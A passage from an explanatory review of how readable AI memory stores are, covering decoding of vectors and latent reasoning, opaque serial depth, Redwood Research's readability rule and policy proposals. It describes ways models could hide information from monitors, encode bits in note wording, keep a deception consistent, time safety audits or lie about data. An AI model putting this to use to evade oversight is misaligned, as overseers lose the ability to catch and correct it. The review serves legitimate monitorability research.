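Some stores would be easy to start with. ElasticMem saves the last hidden vectors of an ordinary language model that has processed ordinary text, so someone could train an NLA on that layer and apply it to the saved vectors. A KV cache needs an extra step because it holds keys and values rather than hidden vectors. The operator could load the cache, run the model on a few neutral words, and use the NLA to describe the hidden vectors at those words. This would show what the model draws from the cache while processing those words, but it might miss whatever they don't cause the model to retrieve.

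Comparing two runs may work better. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original models' activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word. NLA descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. An operator could similarly run a system with and without one memory and describe the difference in activations, so that the description would focus on what that memory adds.

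An auditor with specific suspicions might not need a free-form description of an activation. The method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores how strongly an activation supports particular phrases, so the auditor could test for a suspected drug or name.

For embeddings, vec2text already works somewhat like an NLA, with the encoder serving as the reconstructor. Because the encoder was never trained with the inverter, an exact match is much stronger evidence than a high NLA score.

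### Models that pass vectors to themselves

A few models already carry vectors from one step of their work to the next, and researchers have examined these more closely than any memory store. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a Google DeepMind model that drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over as many as 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current draft and one extra vector for each position:

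s = Σ p(w) · e(w)

Here p(w) is the probability the model currently assigns to word w, and e(w) is that word's vector. The extra vector is a blend of the word vectors, weighted by these probabilities.

If these vectors count as unreadable, the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation without a human-readable step, is up to 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model. Engels and colleagues restricted each vector to a blend of words with a probability above 3%, and scores on maths, science and programming tests didn't fall. More than 85% of the remaining words were the final word at that position, a word from a nearby position, or a word with a similar meaning. If the blends count as readable, the depth is 1.1 times Gemma 4's.

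Operators could apply the same test to a store by replacing each vector with a few words and checking whether the system still works. Soft prompts fail this test, because replacing them with the nearest words loses the improvement they brought. DiffusionGemma passes largely because its design keeps its vectors close to word vectors. Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training on outcomes alone, could make the vectors much more opaque.

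Readable steps also may not show how a model reached its answer. When DiffusionGemma was asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a certain digit 3, it sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw only the final text would miss a step the answer depended on.

Latent-reasoning models produce a series of hidden vectors instead of writing out their working. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues examined a one-billion-parameter model that uses six such vectors. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then each member recruits 2 more. The working is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden vector into the words the model would predict from it, and found the intermediate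 results 8 in the third vector and 16 in the fifth.

Patching confirmed that the model used these values. Accuracy didn't change when the researchers replaced the two vectors with averages from other problems that had the same intermediate values, and it fell when the values differed. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) studied cached latent states, which are closer to memory. It used probes to find directions in these states, and improved the reasoning of models with up to 8 billion parameters by moving the states along those directions.

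Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested four small models on school maths. Among correctly answered problems, they found a complete correct solution in the latent vectors 65% to 93% of the time, if they also counted numbers from the question. They found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time. On two logic tests, however, the models gave almost the same answers without using the vectors. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* likewise reports 96.6% accuracy for one such model with no latent vectors. Anyone who decodes a store should first check that removing it changes the model's output, as the Memorilla variant that ignored its documents also suggests.

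These models may be unusually easy to read because they learned from written solutions. *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, a forum post, found that decoders trained on ordinary text tokens read the vectors better than decoders trained on the vectors themselves, which suggests that the vectors stay close to the form text takes inside the model. Both research teams warn that the tools may work less well on models that learn to reason in vectors without written examples. ElasticMem and Memorilla fall in between, because they start from vectors of real text but their training rewards only useful output.

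### Recurrent models

Recurrent models such as Mamba and RWKV, which have fixed-size states, are the closest well-studied relatives of test-time-updated memory. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three interpretability methods developed for transformers on these models. Steering by adding vectors worked, though often more weakly than in transformers. Probes could find the right answer inside models trained to answer falsely. A refined logit lens worked about as well as it does on transformers.

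Most of these tests read the hidden vectors that pass between layers, which recurrent models share with transformers, rather than the state that serves as memory. Paulo and colleagues did change the state in one experiment. They computed the difference between the states left by the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", and added half of it to the model's state once, just before the reply. The model then told its story about dogs in French. This shows that a direction in the state can have a predictable effect, but not what else the state contains.

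Circuit methods also transfer in part. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, partly worked out how a small Mamba model decides which of two people a sentence refers to. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used patching to look for where the model recalls facts. Some transformer components specialise in the early stage of recall, but the paper found none that do so in Mamba. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), circuits found with sparse autoencoders had stronger causal effects than circuits found with probes, but no single circuit was enough to produce a behaviour.

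*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) provides the most direct reading of a recurrent memory. Its models learned an artificial task, reading pairs of items and later returning the partner of a given one. The states themselves showed no clear pattern, but projecting a state onto the vocabulary produced a table with a row and a column for every word, and its entries closely matched the pairs the model had read.

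This is encouraging for TTT-Linear, whose memory is also a single matrix. But the models were trained only for recall, and each item was one token. In a language model, where keys in deep layers reflect more than one token, projecting onto single words would probably give a less clear list. The changing inner layers of Titans and TTT-MLP would make it even less clear.

### The three tests applied to each store

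Recovery and removal give quite different results for different stores.

| Store | Recovery | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Complete | Delete the note and any copies |
| Embeddings | Often exact for short passages if the encoder is available, otherwise mostly topics | Delete the entry |
| Ordinary KV cache | Nearly complete with the exact weights | Edit the text and recompute |
| Soft prompts and compression tokens | From an exact text to a rough description of a task, depending on the training | Discard the vectors or train new ones |
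| OpenAI's compaction item | Unknown outside OpenAI | Leave out the whole item |
| Latent memory modules | Easy if the system keeps the source text, otherwise not yet demonstrated | Delete the source entry, though saved caches may preserve its influence |
| Test-time-updated memory | No demonstrated method for language models | Reset it and process the edited text |
| Ordinary weights | Whatever prompting can bring out | No simple method |

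Predicting an agent's behavior from its store is about equally hard in every row, including plain text. Someone can rerun the system with the store changed and see what happens, but nobody can reliably tell from the contents alone what an agent will do in a new situation. Embeddings are slightly better when the question is known, because an operator can calculate which notes the search will return.

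### Easier or harder than weights

Several features make stores easier to read than weights. A stored vector often comes from a passage of text that someone still has, whereas a weight reflects small influences from an enormous amount of training data. Items in a vector store are separate, so an operator can remove one without changing the others. Operators can also test reconstructions if the system that wrote the store is still available. They can write known texts into a store and examine the result within seconds, while the equivalent experiment on weights requires more training.

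The forum post *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* suggests that vectors could also be easier to interpret than long written reasoning, because each one compresses a whole thought. The maths models offer some support for this, since one vector held one intermediate result. But Kuratov and colleagues fit 1,568 tokens into a single vector, so one vector can also hold many thoughts.

Stores are harder to study than weights in other ways. A released model's weights are the same for everyone until the next version, so many teams can study them and build on each other's findings. A store may belong to one customer and change within hours. A probe or NLA trained on the underlying model can serve all of that model's customers, but someone still has to run it on each store, and privacy may limit who is allowed to.

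Whether the stored vectors were optimised directly makes the largest difference to which methods carry over. Methods developed on ordinary activations should work reasonably well on vectors that a model computes from ordinary text. Nobody has shown that they work on vectors that gradient descent has adjusted purely for usefulness, and the misleading soft prompts show that such vectors can resemble familiar words while affecting the model in a way those words don't suggest. An encoder's vectors can therefore be much easier to interpret than a self-study Cartridge, even if both represent the same document.

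Test-time-updated memory has the drawbacks of both weights and a changing store. Its one clear advantage over weights is that an operator can rebuild it from saved text. An operator who has discarded the text is left with a set of weights that no other team has studied.

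## Measuring how much computation passes through unreadable memory

A developer who can't read a memory store can still estimate how much computation could pass through it unseen. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and can return to the bottom only as a token the model writes. If a problem takes more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model must therefore write some of its intermediate work as text. An opaque memory gives information another way back to the bottom, because one session can store vectors from its upper layers and the next can take them as input.

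*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computational path that does not pass through a readable bottleneck. A written token is such a bottleneck because anything that passes through it must be in a form people can read.

### Counting the steps

To measure a path, Brown-Cohen and colleagues redraw the network as a circuit of simple operations, each taking one or two numbers. Operations that can run side by side count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps: four additions at once, then two, then one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so making a network much wider makes its circuit only slightly deeper.

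Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any network. Usually nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so published depths are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, a hand calculation gave 4,490 and an automatic calculator gave 5,728.

Depth is a property of the function being computed and doesn't depend on how a service runs it. Reloading an ordinary KV cache therefore adds almost no depth, because the model could get the same result by rereading the earlier text in one pass.

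### Redwood Research's rule for what is readable

Someone still has to decide which points in the circuit are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is there, or looking at what training rewarded. In September 2026, Redwood Research turned the second suggestion into a rule that a developer can apply before training starts. Sheffield and colleagues give three conditions for a readable point:

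1. The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Output from another model that meets the conditions also qualifies.
2. Virtually every possible output got its meaning from that training, or has a clear meaning that people gave it, such as a marker for the end of a text.
3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the outputs as a different kind of data.

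They add a fourth condition, which they think follows from the others. Training must not send gradients backwards through the outputs, because gradient descent would then make small changes to them that help the next layer but mean nothing to a person. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are acceptable, since their gradients start at the written token and don't pass through it.

The two groups disagree about whether blends of several word vectors are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call them readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues call them opaque, because the model was not originally trained on them. Depending on this choice, the depth that Engels and colleagues gave for DiffusionGemma is either 28.6 times Gemma 4's, if the blends count as opaque, or 1.1 times, if they count as readable. The larger figure assumes 48 rounds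 of drafting, but the model normally stops after 12 to 16.

### A worked example

Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful operations in the circuit, which lowers the count. They get 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. Because the conventions matter this much, they recommend that a company with a secret design give its depth as a multiple of a public model's. For a standard transformer, their approximation is

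depth ≈ layers × ( 4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17 )

The brackets mean rounding up, and the width is the length of a hidden vector. The logarithms come from the sums inside each layer, which run over the vector's coordinates and, in attention, over the tokens in context. A model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of

64 × ( 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 ) = 64 × 86 = 5,504

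Doubling the context would add only 64. Linking sessions can add far more, depending on what links them.

| Arrangement | Longest path with no readable step |
|---|---|
| One session | 5,504 |
| 100 sessions linked by text notes | 5,504 |
| 100 sessions, each reading the last one's opaque memory and writing a new one | 550,400 |
| The same, but with a text note in place of the vectors after every tenth session | 55,040 |
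| 99 sessions that each write an opaque memory from text alone, and one that reads them all | 11,008 |

A text note ends the path, so the count starts again in the next session. Vectors let the path continue, and each session adds another pass through the layers. Having more opaque memories doesn't by itself make the path longer. In the last row, each path runs through at most one of the 99 writers before it reaches the final reader.

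According to Sheffield and colleagues, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so the chain of 100 opaque memories is about 32 times as deep as any of them. Linking two sessions with vectors doubles depth immediately, whereas the same researchers estimate that ordinary scaling would double it every three to four years.

The table assumes one read and one write per session. An agent with ten such cycles per session could reach a depth of about 5.5 million. For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the depth of a system with persistent opaque memory unbounded. The number of layers, the width and the context length do not limit it. Counting the writes would give a limit, but the researchers expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

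### How the measure classes different memories

| Design | Effect on depth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes and text summaries | None | Each written token ends the path |
| Opaque memory bank | One pass for each link in the longest chain | The stored vectors have no meaning learned from human material |
| Mamba and DeltaNet states | Moderate | An equivalent calculation can handle the tokens largely in parallel |
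| Weight updates during a session | Large | A gradient step can carry unreadable state from late layers to earlier ones |
| Training between sessions | None | The developer runs it as a separate process |
| A model that writes code to change weights | Usually none | The code is a readable step |

The same rules apply to systems that pass vectors between agents. In LatentMAS, three agents take up to 80 latent steps each, one after another, before a fourth writes the answer, so the longest path is about 240 passes. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's compaction items hold encrypted text or vectors. If they hold text, a session with 30 compactions is no deeper than one without any, but if they hold vectors, it could be 31 times as deep.

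Sheffield and colleagues are least sure about counting weight updates made during a session. They count them because a system that stored its last layer's activations where the first layer could read them at the next token would have no limit on its depth. In principle, someone could choose weights that make backpropagation store activations this way, and it is hard to rule out that a given design would learn to do so.

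Even so, they find most of these designs much less worrying than models that reason in vectors, and they accept that a reasonable definition could treat many of them differently. The least worrying is dynamic evaluation, which takes gradient steps on the text as the model reads it. Training never sends gradients through those steps, so the model seems unlikely to learn to use them to pass information to itself.

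TTT-E2E has no such barrier, because its outer training loop differentiates through the updates. That rewards the model for storing unreadable state that helps it later in the text, and Sheffield and colleagues would count this design even under a looser rule. But they consider occasional updates considerably less bad than passing vectors at every token. The published TTT-E2E model is milder than the worst case they describe, because it updates only occasionally and only in its upper blocks, so its stored state re-enters well above the bottom layer.

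The measure has to exempt training between sessions explicitly. Backpropagation always carries information from a model's outputs to its early layers, so a literal reading of the measure would count every trained model as enormously deep. Sheffield and colleagues exclude training, even when it continues after release, because they see it as something the company does to the system from outside. The exemption no longer applies if the updates start passing information between the steps of a task.

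This line gives oddly different depths to two kinds of memory that people can't read. Suppose one assistant trains its weights every night on the day's conversations, and another saves vectors instead. After 100 days, the first still has a depth of 5,504, while the second has a depth of 550,400.

### Why a verbaliser's text doesn't count

A developer might hope to bring the figure down by turning each vector into words and back again. Sheffield and colleagues consider a system built in this way:

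1. Train a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's final-layer vectors in long blocks of text, and to rebuild the vectors from the text.
2. After each pass, write the description, rebuild the vector from it, and start the next pass with the result.
3. Train the whole system by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers are right.

Every link between passes is now text, and the model that writes it was first trained to imitate human language. But if the text is long enough to rebuild the vector almost perfectly, the system does what it would have done with the vector. The developer could remove the conversions to and from text to save time and get the same answers.

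An exact copy of a 4,096-number vector in text takes about 3,900 tokens, which is roughly eight times as long as the longest descriptions that Anthropic's autoencoders write. A shorter description could still carry the part of the vector that the next pass depends on.

Such text fails the third condition because training optimised it to predict a vector, so the words may turn into an arbitrary code for numbers, whatever they appear to mean. This objection doesn't apply when an auditor uses an autoencoder to inspect a store, because the system's own computation doesn't pass through the description.

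The rule can therefore apply differently to two notes that look alike. Notes count as readable if the model learned to write them through rewards for finishing tasks, even after a great deal of reinforcement learning, but not if it learned to write them so that another network could rebuild its hidden vectors. An inspector would need to know how the developer trained the system, since the notes alone might not reveal it.

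### What the measure misses

Text that has become garbled during training still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible text as well, but worry that companies would then train their models to produce clean English, which could make the text a less accurate record of the reasoning. They also suggest rewording the text and checking whether the system still performs as well. If an agent does much worse with reworded notes, it may have been relying on something in them that people can't see, although rewording can also hurt performance by dropping words such as "probably".

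A low depth also doesn't rule out hidden communication. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks companies to report the measure, concedes that agents could share parts of a KV cache and communicate in a worrying way with only a small increase in depth. A layer normally reads cache entries from the same layer, so a path can cross from one agent to another but can't return to an earlier layer. The path is therefore never much longer than a single pass, even though the entries may carry a great deal of information.

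Cache sharing adds a lot of depth when early layers can read entries from later ones. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. In one proposed version, loops at different depths share a cache, so the total depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

Depth is the same for one model that reasons in vectors and for a large group of such models that also exchange vectors, if both run for the same time. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the most computation that any set of models performs without readable text between them. This measure would rise sharply if a company connected a thousand agents through a shared opaque memory.

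The measure can also give harmless arithmetic too much weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive normalisation procedures. Each procedure adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. But each handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

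For memory, the larger problem is that depth measures what a system could compute, not what it stores. The version of Memorilla that made no measurable use of its documents would have the same depth as if it had used them. When one session saves a password as a vector and the next session reads it, that adds only one link to the chain, even though the password may be exactly what an auditor is looking for.

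### How low is low enough

The sharpest published criticism is that the limits on depth are too high to help. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's Astra model used a looped transformer, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, stated that the depth of its computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* collects the reactions. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. Their shared view so far was that limiting depth helps only if the limit is very low, and Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound".

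The post takes Irving to mean hundreds of layers. On that reading, the example's 64-layer model falls below the range, but two sessions linked by vectors already amount to 128 layers. The post also cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The post's author, who worked on that estimate, isn't very confident in it.

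Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, set a much more generous threshold. Roger counts a system as relying mainly on text if no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses words while the system generates an answer. By Roger's count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so 100 passes linked by vectors would take 40,000, well within the limit. The threshold applies to a single answer, so it may not cover memory that lasts from one session to the next.

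Sheffield and colleagues mention a broader exemption for slow memory. A developer could leave any loop that runs only about once a day or once a week out of the depth calculation, on the grounds that rapid loops are more dangerous. They don't adopt it because they find it "scary" to train a model to keep storing and fetching information that people can't understand. With weekly sessions, the chain of 100 opaque memories would take almost two years to build up, and under the exemption its depth would still be 5,504.

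Pachocki's statement gives no figure for stored state. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind Redwood's measure, objected that the statement was also consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Opaque memory would have a similar dial, because an operator could increase the system's depth by going longer without a reset.

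## Requiring human-readable memory and what it costs

Storing all memory as text limits a system's opaque serial depth to that of a single session. Several researchers want developers to do this, or at least to disclose when they don't.

### Three proposals

The AI researcher Chad DeChant presented the most detailed rules at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning. They cover episodic memory, which is an agent's record of events that it took part in. DeChant worries that such a record could help an agent keep its story straight during a long deception, or work out when safety audits tend to happen. It could also help overseers. Nobody can look up an agent's private history on the internet, so if developers control the record, the agent's own past should be the easiest kind of information to keep from it. DeChant proposes four principles:

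1. People can interpret the memories accurately.
2. Users, or in some cases authorities, can add and delete memories.
3. Developers can detach the memories from the rest of the system, which rules out mixing them into the weights.
4. The agent can't change or delete a memory after forming it.

Requiring memories that people can interpret is less strict than requiring text, because pictures and video also qualify. Raw recordings take up a lot of space, though. At 5 megabits per second, a household robot's camera would fill 18 GB in eight hours. DeChant would therefore also accept compressed memories, if the system can turn them into an accurate account of whatever the user wants to monitor. Vectors with a verbaliser wouldn't yet qualify, because today's verbalisers often add false details.

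The ban on edits by the agent would change current products the most. Claude can rewrite and delete its own files with Anthropic's memory tool, and many systems merge new notes into old ones. DeChant admits that it may be hard to let users edit memories easily while preventing the agent from editing them. A developer could approximate the ban by keeping every earlier version of a file, so that the agent's edits never destroy the original.

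UK AISI's May 2026 advice is less specific. According to Taylor, developers should preserve text-based memory "where possible" and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. The interviewed experts may not all endorse this. The phrase "where possible" leaves each developer to decide how much performance to give up.

In September 2026, Redwood Research asked companies for disclosure instead of a particular format. Ideally, companies would state whether their agents communicate in vectors, whether shared memories are vectors, and whether one agent receives parts of another's KV cache. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, which is how easily overseers can catch a system misbehaving. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, but they might not need to see the designs because employee interviews and a whistleblower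 channel could be enough.

The proposal also covers unreleased models once they match the best public model of six months earlier, partly because a company can abandon an unsuitable design more cheaply at an early stage. But its wording on memory refers only to shared memories. A company whose assistant keeps a separate vector store for each customer might not have to mention those stores, although they should still appear in a report of the system's depth.

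### What laws and company policies require

No law or published company policy appears to require readable memory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company could probably comply with such rules while storing memories as vectors. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute wants to contribute to shared technical standards rather than impose requirements on developers.

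The EU has gone a little further: according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), its code of practice has companies file reports with the EU's AI Office on the monitorability of a model's reasoning. A company could file such a report about an unreadable system. EU data-protection law also entitles people to a copy of their personal data in an intelligible form. A company that held facts about its customers only as vectors might struggle to supply that copy, but the law doesn't prescribe a storage format.

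Companies have written more about readable reasoning than about readable memory. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. OpenAI also sells a compaction service whose output customers can't read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of reasoning. Their recommendation doesn't bind their employers.

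Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) take a firmer line in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

### Why developers might give up text

The usual argument for vectors is that they can hold more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. On this argument, a model that passes on only tokens discards most of what it has computed.

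For memory, this ratio overstates the loss. Even with thousands of optimisation steps, Kuratov and colleagues got only about 4,900 usable bits into a vector of that size, which is about the most that 300 tokens can convey. An agent saving a memory can also write 300 tokens, or 3,000 if it needs them, whereas a model that is reasoning passes on only one token per forward pass and is limited by that token's capacity. Each token of the memory takes one pass to write, and later sessions have to read the tokens again.

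Suppose an assistant keeps 2,000 tokens of notes about a user and reads them at the start of 50 sessions a day. It processes 100,000 tokens of notes every day, most of them unchanged. A model with 8 billion weights does about two operations per weight for each token, so one reading takes about 32 trillion operations, or roughly a tenth of a second on a modern data-centre GPU. Loading 20 stored vectors instead would cut the work a hundredfold, but few users would notice the difference. The saving matters much more for a collection of hundreds of documents, as Memorilla's timings showed.

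An operator can also get much of this saving while keeping the notes as text, by saving their KV cache and reloading it until the notes change. This takes extra disk space.

Text is a poor format for some material. A written description of a floor plan may list every room and its size but omit which way the doors open. A summary of a scanned form may lose which box someone ticked. In both cases a developer can store the image itself, which people can also read. A readable format is harder to find for something the model has learned gradually from thousands of examples, such as how a particular machine sounds shortly before it fails. A recording of one failure wouldn't capture the pattern, and the model may not be able to describe it.

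### What the comparisons support

The published comparisons give stronger evidence that requiring readable text reduces efficiency than that it reduces accuracy. LatentMAS was much faster than teams of agents that communicated in text but hardly more accurate, and much of ElasticMem's lead over text memory came from training. Neither comparison changed only the format, with training and compute held equal.

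The gains also haven't been shown at frontier scale. These studies used openly available models, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might narrow the gap, because they should write better notes and use them better, but they might also widen it. MemGen did better relative to full text on the larger of two models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Leading developers may have run larger comparisons privately. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose roughly how much research computing and how many researchers they devote to designs that could make models harder to monitor. Outsiders could then at least see whether a company thinks such designs are worth pursuing.

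### The AI 2027 forecast

In *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a leading company's AI stores its long-term memory as a bundle of vectors instead of text. Some memory banks last for a single task, and others serve all the agents that work for a particular person or company, or do a particular type of job. The AI also reasons by passing vectors from its later layers back to its early ones, which the scenario calls neuralese.

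Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no leading company had yet put this into its best models. They guessed that the gain in performance was too small to justify the slower training. An ordinary model can predict every token of a training text at once, because the text supplies all the earlier tokens. If each step also needs a vector from the step before, the model must process the text one token at a time. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that by April 2027 research would have reduced this slowdown and increased the gain. They also allowed that this might not happen, and that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English.

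The training penalty should be much smaller for memory that a model writes once per session. To train on ten linked sessions of 10,000 tokens each, a developer would have to run the sessions in order, but the model could still process the tokens within each session in parallel. Training would then take ten sequential steps instead of 100,000. Vector memory could therefore become practical before reasoning in vectors does.

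As of December 2026, the forecast has four months left. No leading company appears to have announced a long-term memory made of vectors, but OpenAI has not disclosed its compaction format, so it is less clear whether shorter-term state uses them. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already in wide use and changes to a model's weights after deployment as still under research.

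The news closest to the forecast concerns reasoning rather than stored memory. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in The Information, *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a technique for improving GPT-6 Astra also made the model reveal less of its thinking. Greenblatt called this possibly the worst development for AI safety so far, if true, according to Hashim. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI told Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that it hadn't intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often.

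### Middle courses

Commercial memory products already mix formats, so developers don't have to choose between text alone and vectors alone. According to *MemTrust* (2026), Letta stores memories in files, Mem0 combines vectors with a graph and a key-value database (unrelated to a KV cache), and Zep keeps a graph of facts and how they change over time.

The simplest mixture of text and vector memory keeps a text copy beside each vector. If the system computed the vector from the text, anyone with the encoder can check or rebuild it. But if the model wrote the vector from its own hidden states and then added a caption, the caption may omit some of what the vector stores. For example, an agent might save a vector after talking to Ana and caption it "prefers morning appointments". The vector could also store her reaction to penicillin or a guess about her income, and an auditor couldn't tell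 from the caption.

Running the system on the captions without the vectors would reveal whether the captions leave out something useful, but only for the tasks that the operator tests.

If a developer trains compression tokens to reproduce their source text, anyone with the model that reads them can recover that text. The vectors may also hold other information. This is easier to check when the encoder's weights are fixed, because an auditor can compress the recovered text again and compare the result with the stored vectors. The check doesn't work on vectors optimised separately for each text. Requiring exact recovery also limits compression. A typical encoder would need about 1,000 vectors to store a 10,000-token document this way, compared with about 385 gist tokens.

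A readable index can show which memories the system used. *The Dynamic Gist-Based Memory Model (DGMM)* (2026) proposes a memory made of explicit concepts and the relations between them. For a cue q at time t, the system recalls a piece of this graph, R(q, t), which people can inspect. They can also compare what the same cue recalls at two different times:

change = Δ( R(q, t₁), R(q, t₂) )

Suppose that in May the cue "antibiotics for Ana" recalls both penicillin and the rash, but in June it recalls only penicillin. The memory, the context or the method of recall has changed, and someone can investigate before Ana gets a prescription. An operator could also set rules for what a cue may recall, such as never recalling one customer's records to answer another's question.

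Requiring a human-readable index guarantees a record of which concepts and relations the system recalled, but not of how the model used them. The guarantee is weaker if the index points to vectors instead of explicit facts, because an entry labelled "Ana's allergies" may also hold other information.

*Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) describes a system that goes further and keeps the record itself in plain text. The system searches this record with explicit database queries, which anyone can run again, and logs every call as it happens. For any response, a reviewer can see what the system retrieved, which query found it, and how the query weighted it. According to the paper, no known embedding-based memory allows this. That seems slightly overstated, since the operator of a vector store can also log queries and similarity scores, although the scores don't explain why a passage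 matched. MOSS has been in use since May 2025 but has not been tested on a benchmark, so nobody knows how many relevant memories its searches miss compared with embeddings.

Replay logs work with any memory format. To reproduce an answer, the operator needs the exact weights, the input, any tool results, the system's random choices, and the state of the memory at the time. With such a log, an investigator can test an explanation by replaying the session without a particular memory, but still has to think of the explanation first. Replaying a year of sessions from the beginning would be slow, so the operator would also want regular snapshots of the memory.

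Logs are useful for text memories as well. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which studies AI companions, points out that users who can see a memory store at all see only its contents at one moment. They can't see what the system discarded, or whether it ever reinforced an entry. A log of changes would show both, but it would also preserve text that a user had asked the company to delete. Removing that text from the log would solve the problem but make some sessions impossible to replay.

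### Objections to a readability requirement

Text memory can mislead its readers, since an agent could save a harmless-looking note that later prompts it to misbehave. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Text can also stop making sense to people. *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* (Andresen) describes OpenAI's o3 model writing about "synergy customizing illusions" as it decided to lie about scientific data.

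Natural-looking text leaves less room for hidden content than a vector. If a 300-token note offers a choice between two equally natural wordings once every ten tokens, a model could hide 30 bits in those choices. That is enough for a nine-digit number but not for a detailed plan, although a few bits could trigger a plan that the model had already learned. Having a different model reword each note before it is stored would disrupt most codes of this kind. An auditor can also check for false notes by comparing them with a log of what the agent did.

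The evidence on whether models can disguise their text has become less reassuring. An earlier OpenAI study found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what appeared in their written reasoning, and that they got worse at this when they reasoned for longer. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, and concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also found that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

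These studies tested reasoning, not saved notes, but a model that can shape its reasoning to suit a reader can probably shape its notes the same way. Requiring text may therefore protect people less as models improve. Switching to vectors wouldn't solve this, because a misleading vector is harder to catch than a misleading sentence.

Human-readable memory may still be too long for people to read. A single evaluation of AI research agents described in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take one person about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. *MemAudit* (2026) also warns that a larger and more structured memory can become harder to audit without clearly improving retrieval.

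People can read selectively, however. They can search a text store for passwords, or have a model label it and then check a sample of the labels. Pilditch and colleagues built a tool that lets a reviewer trace every label back to the part of the transcript it came from. They caution that evaluators have a lot of freedom in how they use language models for analysis, which makes the results harder to reproduce. A model could also label a million vectors, but a reviewer who doubted a label would have no passage to check it against. Reading an agent's notes matters less if automatic tests can fully check its output.

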